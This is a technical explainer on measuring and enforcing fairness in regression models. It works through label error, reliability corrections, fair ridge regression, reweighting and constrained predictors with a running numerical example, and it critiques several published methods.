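Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from image segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to an organ or object and researchers can compare careful labels with less careful ones. These experiments measure differences in accuracy between groups, so they apply to equality of opportunity only by analogy.

Auditing a model against biased labels misstates its true disparity, which *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls the "biased ruler" effect. In that study, the faulty labels made the gap between age groups look larger, but such labels can also make a gap look smaller. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted labels in a set of face photographs. When the corruption level rose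 from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the faulty labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%, so a developer who worked to close the measured gap could have made the true one worse.

*False Confidence* (2026) found a subtler problem in neck scans, where a model and the labels used to score it shared similar mistakes because both came partly from the same expert data. The model's outlines overlapped with experts' outlines by about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with machine-made labels by about 0.97. When the model was scored against the machine-made labels, the gap between age groups shrank, but the variation within groups fell to a quarter of what it was against the experts' labels, and the smaller gap became statistically significant. Regression audits face the same risk when the recorded outcome is itself an estimate, such as an income that a statistical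 agency filled in from other answers. The paper recommends reporting results against expert labels and treating unusually high agreement with any other label as a warning.

### Correcting for random error

If an auditor can have the outcome recorded twice, independently and equally accurately, the two records show how much of the variation is error. The reliability, λ, is the share of the variance within groups that is real, and it equals the correlation between the two records within a group. The corrected coefficient is

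φ_true = φ − ψm(1 − λ)/λ,

where m is the slope from regressing the recorded outcome on S. With codes of −1 and +1, m is half the gap between the groups' average outcomes, so it is 1 in the running example.

Suppose the two records have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. For the accurate predictor, φ and ψ are both 0.5, so φ_true = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.375, and the gap at equal outcomes is 0.75 instead of 1. A direct calculation gives the same φ_true. The variance of y within groups is 2, of which 1.6 is variance in the true outcome, so the slope of ŷ on the true outcome is 1/1.6 = 0.625, leaving 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 for S.

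The correlation has to be calculated within groups. Across the whole population it is 0.87, because the difference between the groups adds real variation, and using that value would give 0.42. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to S, to the prediction and to each other. If the same manager rates an employee twice, both ratings may contain the same mistake, which would make λ too high.

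The auditor cannot detect δ by repeating the measurement, because the same bias enters both records. The auditor needs a better measure of the outcome, at least for a subsample. If that measure uses the same units as the record, the auditor can subtract it from the record and average the differences within each group. With groups coded −1 and +1, the two averages differ by 2δ. Random errors in either measure average out. If the units differ, as when one measure counts illnesses and the other dollars, the auditor can run the check regression on each outcome and see whether φ keeps its sign.

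### Trying a range of plausible errors

Often no better measure exists, and the auditor can only ask how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. For a record with both kinds of error,

φ_true = φ + ψ(δ − (1 − λ)m)/λ.

The table gives the resulting gap between the groups at equal true outcomes, 2φ_true.

| Reliability, λ | Accurate: δ = −0.2 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | Equal-opportunity: δ = −0.2 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 |
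|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The accurate predictor still favours S = +1 in all but one corner of the range of errors. With no random error, its gap would disappear only at δ = −1, where the true gap in average outcomes would be 4 instead of the recorded 2. The finding that the equal-opportunity predictor shows no violation is much more fragile, because most plausible errors turn it into a violation against S = +1.

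For yes-or-no outcomes, the auditor can calculate bounds by counting. In the first section's lending model, the model predicted repayment for 30 of the 40 repayers with S = −1, the same 75% as in the other group. Suppose 6 of the 60 recorded defaulters with S = −1 had in fact repaid. The true rate for S = −1 is then 30/46, or 65%, if the model predicted default for all 6, and 36/46, or 78%, if it predicted repayment for all 6. Because 75% lies between these bounds, six wrong records among 100 people are enough to leave the direction of the gap unknown.

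*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derived such bounds for COMPAS, a score meant to predict reoffending. The data record new arrests, so they miss people who reoffend without getting caught. Critics had dismissed the racial gaps in the score's error rates as a by-product of different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. For most ways of dividing these people between high and low scores, the gaps were larger than those in the recorded data.

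Fawkes and colleagues automated the calculation for many fairness measures and kinds of error, as long as every variable takes a limited number of values. They examined 14 standard fairness datasets and judged that 69% use a questionable proxy for the outcome and 85% have selection problems. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census incomes, the worst-case violation reached the measure's maximum when they allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and 5% of people to be missing. Statistical parity was the most robust measure, equalized odds was less robust, and measures that compare outcomes at equal predictions were the most fragile.

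A worst-case analysis assumes that the errors fall where they distort the result most, which is unlikely. An auditor can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, for example that nobody is arrested for an offence they did not commit, but a wrong assumption gives false reassurance. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding others, so that readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

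## Fitting a regression to a limit on the violation

A developer can limit the violation while fitting the model, instead of auditing the model afterwards. The limit applies to the recorded outcome, so errors in the record carry over into the model. It also makes predictions less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on the criterion. In the running example, requiring statistical parity doubles the average squared error of the best linear prediction, while requiring equality of opportunity raises it by a fifth.

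### Fair ridge regression

The method of Scutari and colleagues starts from a regression of y on S and the decorrelated predictors U, with coefficients α and β. It adds a ridge penalty on α alone and minimises

Σ(y − Sα − Uβ)² + λΣα².

1. Compute U in the same way as for the parity share.
2. Regress y on U to get β. These coefficients stay the same from here on, because U and S are uncorrelated.
3. Regress y on S to get α without a penalty. If the parity share is already within the limit r, stop.
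4. Otherwise, increase λ until the parity share equals r.

A larger λ always reduces the variance of Sα, and therefore the parity share, so only one value of λ meets the limit exactly. The computer only has to search for that value.

With 1,000 people from the running example, the weight on S is 1,000/(1,000 + λ) and the weight on U is 1. A limit of 0.05 requires a weight of 0.23 on S, which takes a λ of about 3,360. The average squared error rises from 1 to 1.59. (For uncorrelated attributes the paper also prints a direct formula for λ, but it squares a term that should not be squared and would give a λ of over 4 million here.)

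The method of Komiyama and colleagues adjusts both sets of coefficients. At the same limit, its exact solution is 0.27S + 1.17U, with an average squared error of 1.56. The larger weight on U adds variance to the predictions, so the limit allows a larger weight on S. Any model that fair ridge regression can produce is also available to this method, so fair ridge regression can match the exact solution on the training data but cannot beat it.

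### Tests on real data

Scutari and colleagues compared fair ridge regression with the methods of Komiyama and colleagues and of Zafar and colleagues on five datasets, covering crime rates, incomes, reoffending, law students' grades and German credit records. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times for each of seven limits between 0 and 0.50. Fair ridge regression had a lower error on held-out cases than Komiyama and colleagues' method at every limit above 0. It also did better than Zafar and colleagues' method on incomes, reoffending and grades, but the differences on the crime and credit data were too small to matter.

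Fair ridge regression even had a lower training error than Komiyama and colleagues' method on the income, grades and credit datasets, which would be impossible if the software had found the exact solution. Scutari and colleagues note that some columns of S were nearly redundant in these datasets, which can make the calculation unstable. Fair ridge regression therefore seems to do better because it can be computed more reliably, not because it offers a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

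At a limit of 0, Zafar and colleagues' method predicted the same value for everyone. It gives each original predictor a single coefficient, so it cannot remove the part of a predictor that S explains and keep the rest. In the running example, schooling is S + U, and a prediction of b × schooling has covariance b with S. That covariance is 0 only if b = 0, which also removes U from the prediction. The other two methods can still use U.

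Scutari also concludes from a demonstration on the income data that fair ridge regression fits best of the three methods at a limit of 0.05. The printed results do not show whether this is right. Fair ridge regression explains 23% of the variance, less than the 25% given earlier for Komiyama and colleagues' method, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only the data for fair ridge regression include 92 people with capped incomes.

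For yes-or-no outcomes, Scutari and colleagues compared their method with Zafar and colleagues' on three datasets. Scutari and colleagues' method classified more accurately at limits up to 0.05 on two of them and equally well on the third, which has only one protected attribute.

All these tests imposed statistical parity. For equality of opportunity, Scutari and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and one simulated example.

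### Why a larger penalty can bring the violation back

To enforce equality of opportunity, Scutari and colleagues propose replacing the parity share with R²_EO in the search for λ. They argue that R²_EO falls to zero as the penalty grows, because the predictions approach Uβ, and U is uncorrelated with S. Scutari later calls it "trivial" to add such a limit. The running example contradicts the argument. For a prediction cS + U,

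φ = c − 0.5 and R²_EO = (c − 0.5)²/(c² + 0.5).

| Weight on S, c | Penalty λ for 1,000 people | φ | R²_EO | fairml's ratio | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 333 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.529 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | −0.25 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1.56 |
| 0 | unlimited | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The violation disappears at λ = 1,000 and then returns with the opposite sign. By the time the predictions are uncorrelated with S, R²_EO is three times its original value.

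The argument fails because U is uncorrelated with S in the whole population but not among people with the same outcome. S and U both contribute to y, so when two people have the same outcome, the one with the higher S tends to have the lower U. The coin tosses in the first section became dependent in the same way once we knew they matched.

The result does not depend on the numbers in this example. Let q be the share of the variance of outcomes within groups that the decorrelated predictors explain. If the weights on U stay at their least-squares values, φ is zero when α is q times its unpenalised value. Here q is one half. A model with q = 0.9 needs to shrink α by only a tenth, and any further shrinkage disadvantages the group with the higher outcomes. Under an unlimited penalty, R²_EO is

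var(Sα)/(var(y) − var(Sα)),

where α has its unpenalised value. This is zero only if S is uncorrelated with the outcome to begin with.

Scutari and colleagues report that R²_EO rises steadily with the allowed parity share in their simulated example. It cannot do so under their own definition, because S strongly affects the outcome in that example. The ratio that fairml computes in place of R²_EO does rise steadily, so they may have plotted that ratio.

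A search that assumes the measure falls steadily as the penalty grows can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the limit on R²_EO is 0.05. Any weight on S between 0.33 and 0.73 meets it, and 0.73 gives the most accurate model, with an average squared error of 1.07. But R²_EO is above the limit both with no penalty and with a very large one, so a standard root-finding routine, which needs one end of its range above the limit and the other below, may report that no solution exists. If the search uses fairml's ratio instead, which does fall steadily, it ends at a weight of 0.16. That model has an R²_EO of 0.22, worse than the unconstrained model's 0.167, and an average squared error of 1.70.

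With one protected attribute, the developer can search on φ instead, because φ falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5 and its sign shows when the penalty is too large. With several attributes, a single penalty may be unable to remove the violation. Suppose two uncorrelated attributes have variances of 1 and 4, and q is one half. The penalty that halves the first coefficient reduces the second by only a fifth, and one large enough to halve the second reduces the first by four fifths.

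Scutari and colleagues also suggest limiting the larger of the parity share and R²_EO to control both criteria at once. In the running example, the larger of the two is at least about 0.077 for every linear predictor that isn't constant, so only a constant prediction meets a joint limit of 0.05.

### The most accurate predictor without a linear violation

Developers do not need a penalty to reach φ = 0. For a linear predictor β₀S + βᵀX, where X contains the original predictors, del Barrio and colleagues write the condition as

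βᵀ(Σ_XS Σ_Y − Σ_SY Σ_XY) + β₀(Σ_S Σ_Y − Σ_SY²) = 0.

Each Σ with two subscripts is a covariance, and each Σ with one is a variance. Dividing by the last bracket gives β₀ = −βᵀC, where

C = (Σ_XS Σ_Y − Σ_SY Σ_XY)/(Σ_S Σ_Y − Σ_SY²).

The paper prints β₀ = +βᵀC, which contradicts the paper's own condition. With U as the only predictor, C = (0 × 3 − 1 × 1)/(1 × 3 − 1) = −0.5. The printed formula then gives the predictor 0.4U − 0.2S, which has φ = −0.4 and an average squared error of 2.8, barely better than predicting the same value for everyone.

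With the correct sign, the formula has a simple meaning. C is the coefficient on S in a check regression with a predictor in place of ŷ, so it measures how far that predictor itself differs between groups at equal outcomes. The developer can remove this difference first:

1. Regress each predictor on y and S, and note the coefficients on S.
2. Subtract those coefficients times S from the predictor.
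3. Regress y on the adjusted predictors, without adding S again.

Each adjusted predictor has φ = 0, so every weighted sum of them does too. Step 3 picks the most accurate sum. The outcome y is used only in fitting, so the developer needs only X and S to predict for a new person.

In the running example, the adjusted predictor U + 0.5S has variance 1.25 and covariance 1.5 with y. Its coefficient is therefore 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, and the prediction is 0.6S + 1.2U, the same predictor that Woodworth and colleagues' correction produced earlier. Starting from schooling instead of U gives 1.2 × schooling − 0.6S, which is also the same predictor.

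| Requirement | Most accurate linear predictor | Average squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S + U | 1 | 67% |
| φ = 0 | 0.6S + 1.2U | 1.2 | 60% |
| φ = 0, with the weight on U fixed at 1 | 0.5S + U | 1.25 | 58% |
| Statistical parity | U | 2 | 33% |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The third row is the best that fair ridge regression can do at φ = 0, because it never changes the weight on U.

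The error added by requiring equality of opportunity shrinks as the inputs become more informative, but the error added by requiring parity does not. If ε had a variance of 1/9 instead of 1, so that q was 0.9, requiring φ = 0 would add only 0.006 to the average squared error. Requiring parity would still add 1, which is nine times the error of the unconstrained model.

### When the formula may not use S

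The predictor 0.6S + 1.2U gives different predictions for people with identical qualifications if they belong to different groups. Del Barrio and colleagues explain that basing decisions even partly on a protected attribute counts as disparate treatment, so a developer may have to leave S out of the formula.

In the running example this rules out every useful predictor based on U. A linear prediction bU has φ = −b/2, which is zero only if b = 0. Nonlinear predictions do not help. Among people with outcome y, U is normal with variance one half, and its mean is (y − 1)/2 for S = +1 and (y + 1)/2 for S = −1. The second distribution is the first moved up by 1, so any prediction that rises with U is higher on average for S = −1. The only predictions from U that satisfy equality of opportunity in full are those that repeat exactly every time U increases by 1, such as the digits of U after the decimal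 point, and they carry almost no information about the outcome. In practice, a developer has to either use S or predict a constant.

With several inputs, a regression may be able to fit the data better within the same limit, because differences in one input can offset differences in another. Schooling has C = 0.5 and U has C = −0.5, so a formula that gives them equal weight has φ = 0. The best such formula is 0.6 × schooling + 0.6U. S is not one of its inputs, but the formula equals 0.6S + 1.2U because schooling minus U is S. A rule against using S therefore has little effect when S can be inferred from the other inputs.

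### When the groups' predictions differ in spread

A linear predictor with φ = 0 satisfies the full condition in the running example, but not in general. Suppose the record equals U for S = +1, but equals U plus an independent error of variance 1 for S = −1. To make average predictions rise equally fast with the outcome in both groups, a linear formula must give the record the same weight b in each. Among people with the same outcome, the predictions then have a variance of 0.5b² for S = +1 and 1.5b² for S = −1. These variances are equal only when b = 0.

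The developer can satisfy the condition by adding random noise of variance b² to the predictions for S = +1, which makes them as unreliable as those for the other group. Two people with S = +1 and identical records would then get different predictions by chance. Del Barrio and colleagues note, following Woodworth and colleagues, that for many distributions and types of model, a constant is the only formula without randomness that satisfies the full condition. Many developers would reasonably prefer to accept unequal spread, report it, and try to improve the records for the second group.

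### Reweighting the training data

*FairReweighing* changes the training data and leaves the regression method alone. Each person receives the weight

W = P(S)P(y)/P(S, y),

which is large for combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if S and y were independent. In the weighted data, S and y are independent. For a continuous outcome, the method estimates these probabilities by counting nearby cases or by smoothing.

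The paper proves that the resulting model satisfies equality of opportunity in the training data if X ⟂ S | y. Most of this result follows from the assumption itself, because if the other inputs are independent of S given the outcome, any prediction computed from them alone satisfies the condition without weights. The weights only stop the model from also using S.

In the running example the assumption fails, but the method still works. A weighted regression of y on S and U gives exactly 0.6S + 1.2U. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, including S. Since y is uncorrelated with S in the weighted data, the predictions are too, so φ is zero there. The weights depend only on S and y, so they do not change how predictions vary among people with the same S and y. As long as average predictions follow straight lines, φ is also zero in the original population.

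This reasoning holds only if S is one of the inputs. A weighted regression on U alone gives ŷ = U, with φ = −0.5, just as an unweighted one does. A developer who reweights the data and then deletes the protected attribute as an extra precaution would undo the correction.

Large weights also make the estimates less stable. Someone with S = −1 and an outcome of 4 gets a weight of 28, because only 1.8% of people with that outcome have S = −1. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 people from the running example carry about as much information as 385 equally weighted ones.

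The experiments used linear regression, with half of each dataset for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. On the grades of 22,407 law students, the estimated conditional mutual information between prediction and race fell from 0.056 to about 0.015, while the variance explained was 53% before and between 52% and 54% afterwards. On the crime data, where the initial violation was more than three times as large, the variance explained fell from 63% to about 56% when race was treated as two groups, and to about 53% when the percentage of Black residents was used as a continuous attribute. FairReweighing left smaller violations than three earlier methods, but the paper acknowledges that none of them was designed for equality of opportunity.

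### How much the last part of the violation costs

A developer who has set a tolerance need not remove the violation completely. For the most accurate linear predictor with a given φ in the running example,

average squared error = 1 + 0.8(0.5 − φ)².

Reducing φ from 0.5 to 0.25 increases the loss by 0.05, and reducing it from 0.25 to 0 adds another 0.15. The earlier tolerance of 0.2 for the gap between groups allows φ to be 0.1. The predictor is then 0.68S + 1.16U, and the loss increases by 0.13 instead of the 0.2 at φ = 0.

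*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* finds a similar pattern for predictions of any kind. It measures the violation by conditional mutual information, I(ŷ; S | y), and usefulness by I(ŷ; y), the information that the prediction gives about the outcome. The frontier is the most information available at each level of violation. If developers choose at random between two predictors for each person and disclose the choice, each measure for the mixture is the average of its values for the two predictors. The paper proves that the frontier with such mixtures is concave, so each further reduction of the same size in the violation loses at least as much information as the one before.

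Disclosing the random choice of predictor changes the measured violation. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each person in the running example and uses S + U for heads and U for tails. At equal outcomes, the first predictor favours S = +1 by 1 unit and the second favours S = −1 by 1 unit. Without the coin results, predictions have exactly the same distribution in both groups at every outcome, so even a perfect audit would find no violation. With the coin results, the violation is 0.136, the same as for either predictor alone. The coin toss is also a poor way to satisfy the condition, because the average squared error is 1.5.

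Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which accuracy and equality of opportunity must conflict. Like the proof for FairReweighing, it assumes that X ⟂ S | y, and it also assumes that every group has some chance of every outcome. Under these assumptions, no predictor that satisfies equality of opportunity can be more informative than the best one that ignores S. According to the paper, the independence assumption may not hold for raw data, and without it the conclusion can be reversed. In the running example, with U as the only other input, the best linear predictor that ignores S explains 33% of the variance and violates equality of opportunity, while 0.6S + 1.2U explains 60% and satisfies it. A developer should therefore not assume that dropping S gives a fair baseline, or that improving on its accuracy requires giving up fairness.

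The paper also trains neural networks with a penalty on the estimated conditional mutual information. It tests them by five-fold cross-validation on five classification datasets, one of which has 20 occupations as outcomes and nine protected groups. On 45,000 bank marketing records, the networks kept nearly all their usefulness until the violation was very small, but reducing it further made them much less useful. Using this penalty for regression would require grouping outcomes into bands, as in an audit.

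### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All these methods require S for the people in the training data. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, try to infer it from the other predictors instead.

1. Assume that some predictors have a different distribution in each hidden group, such as bell curves with different averages, and fit a mixture of these distributions to the data.
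2. Use the mixture to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Regress all the predictors on these probabilities and keep the residuals.
4. Regress the outcome on the probabilities and the residuals, with a limit on the share of the variance of the predictions that the probabilities explain.

When there are more predictors than cases, another procedure selects a small number of useful ones. The limit in step 4 is the parity share computed with estimated groups instead of real ones, so the method aims at statistical parity, not equality of opportunity.

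The mixture identifies people's groups more accurately when the groups are further apart. In the running example, average schooling differs by two standard deviations between the groups, and the more probable group is correct for 84% of people. With two equally large groups, 95% accuracy requires a difference of 3.3 standard deviations, according to Lin and Booth's formula. Yes-or-no predictors contain less information. Two hidden groups require at least three such predictors, because with fewer, different mixtures can produce identical data.

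The limit can still hold when some guesses are wrong. If the mixture is correct, any prediction computed from the predictors in step 1 has the same covariance with the estimated probability of S = +1 as with a 0-or-1 column for actual membership, so removing the first covariance removes the second. The adjustment does reduce accuracy. Lin and Booth derive the variance explained before and after it when S is known. For schooling in the running example, their formula gives a fall from 67% to 33%. They leave the additional loss from estimating S to future work. That loss is severe in this example, where only about 6% of the variance remains explained, because the estimated probability is computed from schooling and removing it takes away most of the information schooling provides about the outcome.

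A more basic difficulty is that the hidden groups in the data may not be the protected ones. A mixture fitted to schooling and place of residence might separate city from country and have little to do with race. Lin and Booth's selection rule for regression makes this more likely. They fit a separate mixture to each candidate predictor, or small set of predictors, and keep the one whose final predictions correlate most strongly with the outcome. This favours groupings that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. If race is strongly related to the outcome and some irrelevant grouping is not, the rule will tend to choose the irrelevant one, and the predictions will still depend on race. To check for this, the developer would need the real protected attribute for at least a sample of people.
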